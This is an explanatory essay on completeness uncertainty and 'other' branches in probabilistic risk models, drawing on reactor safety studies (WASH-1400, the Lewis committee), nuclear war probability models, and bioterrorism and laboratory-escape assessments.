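# Completeness uncertainty and "other" branches in models of nuclear war, pandemics and AI catastrophe

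## What is completeness uncertainty, and why does it matter in catastrophe models?

Completeness uncertainty is the uncertainty in a risk estimate that comes from what analysts leave out of the model, knowingly or not. The term comes from nuclear engineering, but the problem arises with any catastrophe too rare for its frequency to be estimated from past cases, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a disaster caused by AI. Analysts instead break the catastrophe into pathways, which are chains of events that lead to it from normal conditions. They estimate a probability for each pathway and combine the results. The combined figure covers only the pathways they listed.

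Engineers call this method probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) reduces it to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. A scenario missing from the first answer is also missing from the rest of the analysis, because analysts don't estimate probabilities for scenarios they haven't listed.

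### A small example

Suppose a laboratory stores a dangerous virus, and its safety officer wants to know the probability that the virus escapes in a given year. The escape is the top event, meaning the catastrophe whose probability her model estimates. She lists three pathways to it, with numbers invented for illustration.

| Pathway | Calculation | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| An infected worker goes home | Exposure (4%) × worker fails to report it (25%) | 1.0% |
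| Contaminated air leaves the building | Filter fails (5%) × alarm fails (10%) | 0.5% |
| A courier takes out a live sample labelled as dead | Direct estimate | 0.2% |

She can draw this as a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from the top event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The three pathways meet at an OR gate under the top event, because any one of them is enough to cause it. Lower down, an AND gate joins the filter failure and the alarm failure, because both must happen before contaminated air gets out unnoticed. An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, here the worker's exposure, and branches at each success or failure that may follow. For example, the worker may report the exposure and go into quarantine, or may not report it and go home.

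If the pathways are independent, the OR gate gives the probability that at least one of them occurs:

1 − (0.990 × 0.995 × 0.998) = 0.0169, or about 1.69% a year.

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables in which each variable's probability depends on its direct causes. It is useful when failures share a cause. Suppose maintenance is poor in one year out of five. In those years, the filter fails with probability 17% and the alarm with probability 34%. In other years, the probabilities are 2% and 4%. The averages are still 5% and 10%, but the chance that both fail in the same year rises from 0.5% to 1.22%, and the total rises to 2.40%.

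Now go back to the simpler calculation and add a fourth pathway that the officer never thought of, a theft, with a probability of 1%. The true total is 2.68%, and she has computed 1.69%. Call the figure from listed pathways the known risk and the figure from all pathways the total risk. If the unlisted pathway has probability q and is independent of the rest, then

total risk = known risk + q × (1 − known risk).

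Leaving out a pathway can only lower the computed total, because the term each pathway adds is never negative. This holds even if the pathways aren't independent, since every year in which a listed pathway leads to an escape is also a year in which some pathway does. A wrong failure rate, by contrast, can be too high or too low.

### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has to decide how far to trust calculations of this kind. Its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), better known as NUREG-1855, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness. For example, a pump with a known failure rate may or may not fail tomorrow. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge,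 and the guidance divides it into three types.

Parameter uncertainty concerns the model's numerical inputs, such as the failure rate of a valve. Analysts describe it with probability distributions and carry those through the calculation. Model uncertainty arises where experts have not agreed on how to represent something, such as the behavior of a reactor coolant pump's seals after they lose cooling. Analysts usually pick one approach and check how much the result changes under another. Completeness uncertainty concerns contributors to risk that the model leaves out. *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) traces this three-way division to work by Vesely and Rasmuson in the 1980s and finds it still common in nuclear risk documents.

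An analyst can vary a doubtful failure rate or a disputed seal model and see how the answer changes. The resulting error bars do not cover a missing pathway, because the calculation contains nothing to vary for it.

Drouin and colleagues then separate known omissions from unknown ones. An omission is known if someone can name the missing item. For example, a plant may have no earthquake analysis, or analysts may skip fires set off by earthquakes because they lack the resources or expect the contribution to be negligible. Analysts can address a known omission by screening, which means showing that the item contributes too little to matter, or by bounding, which means using a deliberately pessimistic estimate in place of a detailed one. The laboratory's safety officer might leave floods out of her model because the building floods at most once in 10,000 years. Even if every flood released the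 virus, the total would rise by no more than 0.01 percentage points.

Analysts can't make such an argument for a pathway that nobody has recognised, because they can't make pessimistic assumptions about something they don't know exists. Drouin and colleagues accept this limit and apply bounding analysis only to sources of incompleteness that analysts know exist. For the rest, they use other methods, such as safety margins. A margin may well protect a plant against an accident that nobody foresaw, but it doesn't provide an estimate of that accident's probability. The boundary between known and unknown incompleteness is also less clear than in the definitions. Drouin and colleagues' examples of known incompleteness include phenomena whose existence nobody has recognised, as well as effects that analysts recognise but have no agreed way to model.

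### WASH-1400 and the Lewis committee

Completeness became a subject of public argument in the 1970s with the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began the study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It took 60 people, three years and about four million dollars. American commercial reactors of the relevant type had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, so Rasmussen's team had to calculate the probability of a core melt instead of estimating it from past melts. They arrived at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year and estimated that their probabilities could be off by a factor of five either way. In the executive summary, they wrote that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than a fleet of 100 reactors to kill large numbers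 of people.

When the estimate is that small, one overlooked pathway could make up most of the total. Including a pathway with a probability of one in 5,000 a year would have multiplied the estimate by five.

The NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) describes how the team also cut most accident sequences from its list. For the pressurised water reactor, the team began with about 130,000 conceivable sequences and discarded all but 650 or so as physically meaningless. It dropped most of the rest because other sequences with a similar release of radioactivity were far more likely, which left 78. To justify dropping a sequence, the team bounded its probability by treating double and triple failures as single ones, which overstates their probability. The result still had to be about a hundredfold below the probabilities of the sequences the team kept.

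That is a reasonable way to handle known omissions, but the team went further. They said that asking "what if such-and-such were to happen?" about a failure inside the plant was "not a meaningful question" if the failure fell outside the event tree. (They made an exception for external forces and sabotage.) This holds only if the tree left nothing out, which was the point in dispute. Elsewhere in the same reply, they conceded that they could not be certain of having found every significant common mode failure, in which one cause disables several components at once. They thought any they had missed were unlikely to change the results, because a procedure called smoothing shifted 10% of the probability of each category of radioactive release into neighbouring categories.

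Critics were not reassured because, in Kaplan and Garrick's paraphrase, the real list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so no amount of care can rule out the scenarios nobody has thought of or make the result trustworthy. Kaplan and Garrick granted the point and proposed an "other" category to meet it, but they denied that it was an argument against building reactors, because any alternative also needs a risk analysis with the same limitation. They were right that the alternatives share the limitation, but it need not be equally large for each of them, since engineers have had much longer to learn how old technologies fail than new ones.

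Fierce attacks on WASH-1400 led the NRC to set up an outside review committee in 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Its seven members included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) rejected the charge that fault trees and event trees are fundamentally flawed, since they are only a way of applying logic. They also dismissed smoothing as "arbitrary, unnecessary, and plain wrong". They held that nobody can make such trees mathematically complete, and that the important question is whether analysts can show, with reasonable assurance, that they have omitted only small contributions. The committee counted an omission as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

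The members disagreed about whether WASH-1400 had met this standard. Nobody had found a new sequence since its publication that doubled or tripled the estimated risk, but some members admitted to "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Some argued that if large unlisted pathways existed, several hundred reactor-years of operation should have begun to produce precursors, which are events that go part of the way along a pathway and stop. Nobody had recognised any, with the possible exception of a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. These members concluded that unidentified sequences might raise the risk by a small increment or at most a small multiple, but not by a factor of ten. Frank von Hippel dissented, questioning whether anyone could be confident, for a system as complex as a nuclear plant, that the total probability of known and unknown sequences lay well below the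 limit set by experience.

That limit was loose. If the true rate of core melts had been ten times the WASH-1400 estimate, the chance of seeing no melt in 300 reactor-years, roughly the experience then available with the largest reactors, would still have been about 86%. The clean record was very weak evidence against a large gap. The optimists' case depended on the absence of precursors, and people can only count a precursor if they recognise it as one.

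The committee agreed that a factor of five was too narrow for the uncertainty. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate itself was too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions. Omitting accident pathways lowers the estimate. But Rasmussen's team had also given no credit for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, and that omission raised the estimate.

Forty years later, in the conference keynote *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) called incompleteness the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stands out over all others. He was mostly referring to known omissions, such as recovery after an accident, accidents at several reactors on one site, or sabotage. He argued that analysts know how to do more complete assessments but choose not to, too often because regulations do not require them. His argument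 is a good reason to model more, but it provides little evidence about pathways that nobody has imagined.

### Unlisted and underrated pathways

An accident can surprise everyone even when its pathway was on the list, if the probability assigned to it was too low. In the laboratory example, the officer listed the air-filter pathway and gave it 0.5%, but she should have given it 1.22% if poor maintenance affects both the filter and the alarm. She left the theft off the list entirely. Both mistakes make the computed total too low, and they look alike to an outside observer.

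In WASH-1400, Lewis and colleagues found a good example of an event that Rasmussen's team had thought of but had no sound way to quantify. The team wanted the probability that three adjacent control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail in a boiling water reactor. For a low estimate they assumed that rods fail independently, which gives one in a trillion. For a high estimate they assumed that in 1% of the cases where one rod fails, all of them do, which gives one in a million. They then took the geometric mean, one in a billion. Lewis's committee pointed out that the ordinary average of the two is close to one in a million, hundreds of times higher. Operating experience also suggested that the shutdown system as a whole was four to five times more likely to fail on demand than WASH-1400 estimated.

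Critics often mix complaints about what a model omits with complaints about the values it uses. In *Failing the Grade*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, Lochbaum (2000) objected that the risk studies of American nuclear plants considered only damage to the reactor core and ignored the used fuel in storage pools. This was a known omission. He also objected that the studies assumed too few mistakes by workers and too reliable a backup shutdown system. The models already included both of these factors, but with values he considered wrong.

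When a model includes a pathway but underestimates its probability, better data or a better treatment of shared causes can correct the estimate, and a realistic error band may already cover the error. None of these helps with a pathway that is missing from the model. The distinction also matters when interpreting past accidents, because anyone who counts every surprising accident, including Three Mile Island, as proof of a missing pathway may overestimate how much the models leave out.

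Real accidents are harder to classify as listed or unlisted than invented ones, because each entry on a list is a category. As Kaplan and Garrick observed, "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. Nearly any accident can therefore count as listed or as new, depending on how broad the categories are. The Browns Ferry fire is an example. Rasmussen's team considered large electrical fires while writing the draft of its study but did not quantify them. In the final version it did, and reported no significant effect on the results, but the Lewis committee was unconvinced. A workable test is whether the model, as it stood before the accident, gave the pathway any probability. By that test, the fire was unlisted in the draft and listed in the final study, though perhaps underrated.

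Analysts have three techniques for pathways that fail the test. They can add an "other" branch, a residual category for every pathway not in the model, and give it a probability. They can run a pathway search, in which a team, often independent or adversarial, looks for pathways that the model omits. Or they can work out a surprise rate, which is how often events of a kind missing from an earlier list have occurred per unit of experience.

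## Which pathways do nuclear war and pandemic models leave out?

Reactor analysts can start from drawings of a plant and trace how its parts might fail. Analysts of nuclear war have nothing similar, so they have to decide which pathways to include. Of three models published between 2008 and 2018, one covers a single type of crisis, one covers false alarms, and one attempts to cover every pathway. Only the two narrower models came with probabilities.

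### A crisis over Cuba

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for his work on cryptography, published the narrowest model in 2008. He wanted to know how likely nuclear deterrence between the United States and Russia was to fail, but he modelled only wars that grow out of a crisis over Cuba. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, divided that pathway into four steps. An event occurs that could start a major crisis, the event does start one, someone uses a nuclear weapon, and the war becomes full-scale. Multiplying the rate of the first step by the probabilities of the other three gives

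0.06 × 0.33 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.0002 to 0.005,

or about 0.02% to 0.5% a year.

*Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), a news article about Hellman's work, lists the three initiating events behind the first number: the deployment of American missiles in Turkey from 1961, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and a plan to install missile defences in eastern Europe. Three events in 50 years is a rate of 0.06 a year. One of the three led to a crisis, so the probability that an initiating event leads to a crisis is put at 0.33. There are no historical examples of the last two steps, so Hellman tried a range of values for each.

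Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, argue that he should have used ranges for the first two numbers as well, because a slightly different history could have produced one initiating event or five. They are right about the small sample, but the number of initiating events cancels out. Whether there were three events in 50 years or five, if one became a crisis, the rate is one crisis in 50 years. The model therefore depends on a count of one, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A standard 90% interval for a count of one runs from about a twentieth of the estimated rate to almost five times that rate.

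All of this is parameter uncertainty. Hellman also acknowledged that his approach is incomplete: it ignores other causes of war and therefore underestimates the risk. He called the result a lower bound and compared the risk to that of living among "at least" 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants. But the result is certain to be a lower bound only if the numbers for the Cuban pathway are not too high. If fewer than one crisis in ten would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, even the 0.02% could be an overestimate for that pathway, and nobody knows whether the missing pathways would make up the difference.

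By 2020, Hellman had come to prefer a simpler method for a first estimate. He described it in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020), his advice to a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. ("NRC" here means the National Academies' National Research Council, not the reactor regulator.) He argued that a probability of 10% a year is almost surely too high, because the world would then have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through 60 years without a nuclear war. A probability of 0.1% a year seems too low, because it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war. That leaves about 1% a year, or a range of 0.3% to 3%.

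This estimate covers every pathway without listing any. If it and the 2008 range were both correct, Cuban crises would account for between a fiftieth and a half of the total risk. The 1% figure is too weakly supported to treat the remaining risk as a measure of what the 2008 model leaves out. Its upper limit comes from the historical record, but its lower limit comes from a judgment about what seems plausible. Hellman reported that the vast majority of about 1,000 people he had informally polled over ten years shared this judgment, which shows only that it is common.

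He still recommended pathway models for finding ways to reduce the risk. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, adds that such an analysis can identify pathways to nuclear use that people might otherwise miss. A pathway model can therefore be worth building even for someone who doesn't trust its total.

### False alarms

A false alarm can start a war that neither side wants, and analysts have studied this pathway more closely than most. *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (Baum, 2018) reviews a 1985 calculation by Marsh. American data suggested about one false alarm a year. Under some launch procedures, officers need alarms from both radar and satellites before they treat an attack as real. For an intercontinental missile, the second alarm has to come within the missile's flight time of 27 minutes. Marsh put the probability of two false alarms within that time at 0.000051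 a year, or about once in 20,000 years.

That number is 27 minutes as a share of a year. It is correct if the two alarms are independent, but a single real event, such as the launch of a large research rocket, might set off both. A calculation that assumes independence misses this shared cause, as it did for the filter and the alarm in the laboratory example.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a full fault tree around false alarms. Their top event is an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one side wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. They modelled the American procedure step by step:

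1. One sensor system reports a possible attack, and operators hold a Missile Display Conference to examine the report.
2. A second sensor system confirms it, and officers hold a Threat Assessment Conference.
3. If the officers have high confidence in the warning, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president, who decides whether to launch.

The president may have up to half an hour to decide how to respond to an apparent missile attack, or almost no time if the missile seems to come from a submarine close to the coast. The basic calculation multiplies the annual rate of false alarms by the probability that an alarm passes each stage. Barrett and his co-authors applied it separately to periods of calm and crisis, since leaders are more likely to believe an alarm in a crisis. They also distinguished ordinary false alarms from a terrorist nuclear attack that one country mistakes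 for a strike by the other. Another branch covers an alarm during a crisis that nobody resolves in time.

Baum gives a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.02% to 7% a year under one set of assumptions. Under another, in which leaders never believe a false alarm in calm times, the range is 0.001% to 5%, a 5,000-fold difference.

Even that wide range excludes most kinds of nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues set aside deliberate first strikes and accidental or unauthorised launches in their introduction. Readers can allow for these omissions, but other gaps are harder to see because they lie inside branches that the tree does contain. The team lacked public information about the Russian warning system, so they assumed it works much like the American one. They took the rate of ordinary false alarms from American data for 1977 to 1983, so the rate excludes any kind of false alarm that first appeared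 later. They left out what might make a terrorist attack look like a Russian or American one, partly because data were scarce and partly to avoid helping terrorists. They also conceded that some interactions between components may be impossible to predict because the systems are so complex.

Adding the Cuban estimate to the false-alarm estimate would count some wars twice, because a false alarm during a Cuban crisis belongs to both models. The sum would also leave out 35 of the 36 possible pairs of opponents among the nine nuclear-armed states, because both models cover the same pair. Many of the omitted pairs, such as Britain and France, add little risk, but India and Pakistan have fought several wars.

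### Fourteen scenarios

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett set out to cover all important pathways between all relevant states. They define nuclear war as a nuclear attack by one state on another, so a terrorist bomb or an accidental explosion counts only if it leads to such an attack.

Their model first divides wars according to what the attacking state believes. In one branch, the state believes that it faces a major threat but is not under nuclear attack, and it strikes first on purpose. In the other, it wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack, and it strikes in what it thinks is retaliation. The rate of nuclear war is the sum of the two branches:

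rate of war = (rate of threats × chance that a threat leads to a first strike) + (rate of false beliefs × chance that a false belief leads to a launch).

Further divisions produce 14 scenarios. To show how often each has begun, Baum and colleagues collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, including the one that did, in 1945.

| Attacker's belief | Pathways | Scenarios | Incidents |
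|---|---|---|---|
| Not under nuclear attack | Intentional escalation of a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis | 3 | 29 |
| Not under nuclear attack | Inadvertent escalation of a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis | 3 | 5 |
| Under nuclear attack (wrongly) | A nuclear explosion that is not an act of war | 4 | 11 |
| Under nuclear attack (wrongly) | A false alarm | 4 | 15 |

Debates about nuclear weapons traditionally focus on the three scenarios in the first row. The other 11 involve some kind of mistake. Deterrence works by persuading leaders that a nuclear attack would be a bad choice, so it offers less protection against a war that leaders start by mistake. Listing more pathways can therefore change how people judge a policy, even before anyone estimates probabilities.

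The first split must cover every possible nuclear war, whereas an ordinary list of causes may leave some out. Whoever strikes first either believes that a nuclear attack on their country is under way or does not, even if the war starts in a way nobody has imagined.

The branches as defined fall slightly short of this, because the first also requires the attacker to believe that it faces a major threat. A government that used nuclear weapons purely for conquest, without feeling threatened, would fit neither branch, though a small change to the wording would fix that. Other wars fall within the branches but are hard to classify, because beliefs come in degrees and people within a state may believe different things. A president may think it 60% likely that an attack has begun. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges on the Soviet submarine B-59, whose crew had been out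 of contact with Moscow and did not know whether war had begun. The captain ordered a nuclear torpedo to be readied. Accounts conflict on how close he came to firing it and whether he had the authority to do so. Baum and colleagues place unauthorised launches of this kind in a grey area between the branches.

### Events that fit no lower branch

Below the first split, most of the divisions are lists of examples, which may not be complete. For false alarms, Baum and colleagues first ask whether a real event looked like an attack or the monitoring system made a mistake, which again covers nearly every case. They then divide real events into military exercises and nonmilitary events, and mistakes into human error and technical glitches. Hacking a warning system to fake an attack would fit none of these four categories, since a deliberate deception is neither an error nor a glitch.

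In March 2022, after the list was written, a technical malfunction during maintenance launched an Indian missile into Pakistan. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), the report of the committee that Hellman had advised, includes the incident. If Pakistani officers had mistaken the missile for the start of a nuclear attack, the incident would have belonged in the other half of the list, under real events that look like an attack, because the missile was real and the monitoring system had made no mistake. It would have fit neither of the two narrower categories there, because the launch was military but not an exercise, and there was no nuclear explosion.

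The difference matters when estimating rates for the model. An analyst who estimated the rate of all real events that look like attacks would include accidental missile launches without having to think of them. If the analyst instead added separate estimates for exercises and nonmilitary events, the total would omit accidental launches and be too low, even though the method would look more careful.

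The first branch has a similar gap. It can start only with a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis. The National Academies committee lists seven classes of nuclear war, the first of which is preventive war, where a state attacks a country that has no nuclear weapons, or has only begun to acquire them, to stop it from starting a nuclear war later. Governments have considered such attacks but never carried one out. If the attack came without warning, no war or crisis would precede it. Analysts could broaden "crisis" to include the attacker's secret deliberations, but past crises were mostly public confrontations, so they would be a poor guide to how often such an attack might happen.

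Sorting incidents into the scenarios raises the same problems, as Baum and his co-authors recognise. They point out, for example, that the Ukrainian conflict that began in 2013 could count as a war or a crisis, depending on whose point of view one takes. Some of their choices are debatable. In 1966, a French bomber took off with a nuclear weapon after a short circuit caused a display screen to show a launch order. They classify this as a nonmilitary event, although it looks more like a technical glitch.

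Baum and his co-authors report no incidents for two of their 14 scenarios, but one of these, near-accidents with nuclear weapons on foreign soil, should have at least two. They count the 1968 crash of an American bomber at Thule as an accident on home soil, although Thule is in Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. They also omit Palomares, a Spanish village where an American bomber lost four hydrogen bombs after a mid-air collision in 1966. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off on impact, without a nuclear explosion. An analyst who took the empty category as evidence that such accidents don't happen might have dropped the pathway from the model.

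The team warned against reading the counts too literally. They expected to have found a large share of the incidents in conventional wars and of those involving the United States, which is comparatively open about its mistakes, but only a small share of those related to nuclear terrorism.

Baum and colleagues describe their scenarios as "covering perhaps the entire range" and say that other analysts can extend the model if someone identifies a new scenario. Until someone identifies a missing pathway, though, the total is too low, because the model has no residual branch to account for it. They found their scenarios by reading earlier studies and collecting past incidents. This method is sensible, but it favours pathways that have already begun at least once or that someone has already written about.

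The model also includes no probabilities, because estimating them would have required a great deal of guesswork. Experts disagree even about how dangerous the known incidents were. Some argue that many came close to nuclear war, and others that none since 1945 has. The model therefore gives good reason to think that earlier estimates left out a lot, but no way to calculate how much.

### What the National Academies committee asked for

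Congress requested the National Academies study in a defence law for 2020. The committee advised on method, and its task did not include estimating the risk itself. It warned that its seven classes of scenario were only examples, and that analysts have to include every class they can envision or their results will underestimate the risk. It also noted that the classes overlap. For example, a war could be both accidental and misinformed, so adding up the classes' probabilities would count some wars twice.

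According to the National Academies, anyone estimating the overall risk has to consider both whether the set of classes is complete and whether the scenarios within each class are. The Indian missile shows that a model can include the right class and still omit the scenario, so the second question needs separate attention.

The committee described a trade-off that helps to explain why the three models differ so much. Analysts who describe a scenario in detail can study its steps, but each added detail makes that scenario less likely and increases the number of other scenarios. A broader description covers more possibilities but gives them less to base an estimate on. Hellman's four steps are specific enough that he could look up the history of the first two, but nobody can look up how often "a belief of threat" leads to nuclear war. A model with broad enough branches can be complete, but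 its probabilities will come mostly from judgment.

The National Academies committee said that identifying the scenarios is one of the major challenges in applying probabilistic risk assessment to nuclear war. It added that further study can increase uncertainty, for example when analysts discover a new way for a system to fail. A team that searches hard for missing pathways may therefore finish with a wider uncertainty range than a team that doesn't search. A reader who judges models by their precision would then prefer the less thorough model.

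The committee also warned about unidentified assumptions, such as that a system will operate as its designers intended. The National Academies cite psychological research on why people fail to recall or imagine pathways when they draw up fault trees. In its second phase, the committee criticised planning around a worst case or a most likely case, because a wider set of scenarios gives analysts a better chance of finding rare ones.

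According to the second-phase report, also titled *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a reliable analysis must describe, realistically and "in principle" completely, all the ways the present could lead to the outcome. None of the three models meets this standard, and the committee said the task is especially difficult where people have little or no direct experience. The report's practical advice, like the bounding methods in the reactor guidance, works only for pathways that an analyst can envision.

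### Bioterrorism with 28 agents

Analysts of biological catastrophes have tended to assess deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents separately. The US Department of Homeland Security's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, completed in 2006, covered deliberate attacks and used an event tree with 17 steps. The tree began with a group's decision to attack, followed by its choice of target and agent, its acquisition and production of the agent, and several points at which the authorities might intervene. The probability of each branch depended on the earlier ones, and a separate calculation estimated the casualties.

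A National Research Council committee reviewed this work in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) and concluded that the department should not use it in its existing form. One problem was that the tree covered only 28 agents and left out attacks with any other. The committee asked for a way to quickly assess newly recognised and poorly understood threats. Engineered organisms are an example, since a list of known agents can't include one that nobody has made yet.

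This design is weaker than the first split in the nuclear war model. A branch for "any other agent" would complete the list of 28, much as the World Health Organization's placeholder "Disease X" does for research planning. But analysts would then have to estimate the probability and casualties of an attack with an agent they know nothing about. Leaving the branch out avoids those estimates only by treating the probability of such an attack as zero.

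The committee objected even more strongly to how the tree represented terrorists. Analysts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices as if they were equipment failures, although attackers may observe a country's defences and pick an unguarded pathway. The committee also wanted the department to consider economic and agricultural damage as well as deaths and illness. Leaving out that damage would not affect the estimated probability of an attack, but it could change which attacks seem most important.

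### Escapes from laboratories

Unlike nuclear war and large bioterrorist attacks, laboratory accidents have left a record of complete pathways. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on a farm in Surrey, England. The disease is harmless to nearly all people but spreads very quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs. The strain matched one that laboratories were using a few kilometres away at Pirbright, where a government-funded research institute shared a site with a vaccine manufacturer. The disease eventually infected animals on eight farms.

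Investigators from Britain's Health and Safety Executive reconstructed a likely pathway for the virus's escape, though they could not prove it. Wastewater that still contained live virus after a first chemical treatment entered the site's drains on its way to a second. The drains were old, with damaged pipes and poorly sealed manholes, and heavy rain that summer probably helped contaminated water reach the soil. Construction vehicles then drove through the mud and carried it onto a road that ran past the first farm. People on the site had known for years that the drains needed work but had not settled who would pay.

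As with the Indian missile, people had identified the broad category but not the particular pathway. The site treated its wastewater twice because everyone understood that wastewater could carry the virus out. But a fault tree with one entry for "treatment fails" would not have covered what happened, because the virus leaked out before the second treatment. A more detailed tree might have included leaking pipes but still omitted the construction traffic.

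The US Department of Homeland Security later planned to study the same virus at a new animal-disease laboratory, the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF), in the middle of cattle country in Manhattan, Kansas. Congress required a risk assessment of the site and an independent review by the National Research Council, both of which came out in 2010. The department's figures implied a nearly 70% chance that the virus would escape and infect animals outside the laboratory within 50 years, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion.

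Even so, the reviewers thought the true risk could be considerably higher, partly because of what the assessment left out. It did not account for the daily cleaning of the rooms that would hold large infected animals, the laboratory's closeness to Kansas State University's veterinary clinics and football stadium, or staff moving between university buildings. The cleaning is a missing pathway out of the laboratory, while the clinics and stadium would give a virus that had already escaped more chances to spread.

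Homeland Security produced a new assessment in 2012, after engineers had developed the design further. The department now estimated a 0.11% chance over 50 years of an escape that led to an infection. The annual estimate had fallen roughly a thousandfold, from about 2.4% to about 0.0022%. A second National Research Council committee agreed that the new assessment was much better than the old one, but did not believe the result. This time the reviewers thought that the assessment assumed too few human errors, underestimated how much infectious material would be available to escape, and did not deal properly with failures that depend on one another.

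As with WASH-1400, the very low 2012 estimate is very sensitive to omissions. Adding a missed pathway with a probability of 0.1% a year would have raised the 2010 estimate from about 2.4% to 2.5%, but it would have multiplied the 2012 estimate by more than 45. Better engineering can make a laboratory safer, but as engineers close the listed pathways, unlisted ones make up a growing share of the remaining risk.

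The NBAF assessments included wastewater among their release pathways. But they were written after the drain leak at Pirbright, and with knowledge of it, so this shows little about how well such models anticipate accidents. The bioterrorism assessment predates Pirbright, but it covered only deliberate attacks, so accidental leaks were outside its scope.

### Comparing strains instead of estimating totals

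In 2014, the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments, meaning here experiments that could make influenza or certain coronaviruses more transmissible or more harmful. The National Institutes of Health then commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits. Its *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016) is the largest assessment of research on viruses that might cause a human pandemic, and covers laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse and the risks of publishing results. Data on how often people make mistakes in laboratories were scarce. The team mainly compared the risk from a modified virus with the risk from a natural one, instead of relying on an absolute probability of a pandemic.

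Some omissions cancel out in such a comparison. Suppose a virus escapes from a laboratory with probability p each year, and an escaped modified strain is five times as likely as an escaped natural strain to start a pandemic. The modified strain is then five times as dangerous whether p is one in 100 or one in 1,000. If the analysts overlooked a leaking drain, their estimate of p is too low for both strains, but the ratio between them stays the same.

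The ratio is wrong if the missing pathway affects one strain more than the other. A thief might want the modified virus because it is modified, or someone might recreate it from a published description. If the analysts leave out pathways like these, the comparison will make the modified strain look safer than it is. A government also cannot use the ratio to judge whether the risk from either strain is small enough to accept. For that it needs an estimate of p, which again requires listing every way out of the laboratory.

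## How can a probability be given to an "other" branch?

Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an "other" category, as line N+1, to a list of N scenarios, which makes the list logically complete. They admitted that this looks like a trick but thought it was a little more than that, because it replaces an open-ended worry about scenarios nobody has thought of with a question that has a numerical answer, namely what probability the last line should have.

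Kaplan and Garrick proposed assigning a probability to the "other" category in the same way as to any other scenario on the list, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In their example, engineers estimate how often a turbine at a particular power plant shuts itself down. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over how often this happens, based on what they know about turbines in general and the record of similar plants. They then revise the prior using the number of shutdowns at the plant itself over a given number of years. For the "other" category, the record at every plant is zero events, because analysts would have added any such scenario to the list as soon as it occurred. Kaplan and Garrick called this record "a perfectly good piece of evidence like any other".

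### What a count of zero is worth

Suppose events happen at random, at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5% when λT equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. Any higher rate would make a clean record surprising, so

95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3/T.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to the European Nuclear Society's *Operating experience with nuclear power plants*, the world's power reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years by the end of 2012. If no accident in that time had come from an unlisted pathway, the bound on the "other" branch would be about 0.0002 per reactor-year. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* now gives more than 20,000 reactor-years, which would lower the bound to 0.00015. Eighty years without a nuclear war give a much weaker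 bound of 3/80, or nearly 4% a year.

Even the reactor bound is loose compared with the estimates it is meant to correct. WASH-1400 estimated the probability of a core melt at 0.00005 per reactor-year. With 15,000 clean reactor-years, the "other" branch could still be four times as large as that estimate. With the about 300 reactor-years available to the Lewis committee, it could have been 200 times as large.

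An analyst who wants an estimate rather than a bound also needs a prior, and when the count is zero, the estimate depends heavily on which prior the analyst picks. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. Under several priors meant to express ignorance, the bound ranges from 1.8% down to almost zero. With a prior based on the old agent, which had caused about 15 serious reactions per 10,000 patients, the bound fell to 0.11%, and the probability of a serious reaction in the next patient was 0.022%.

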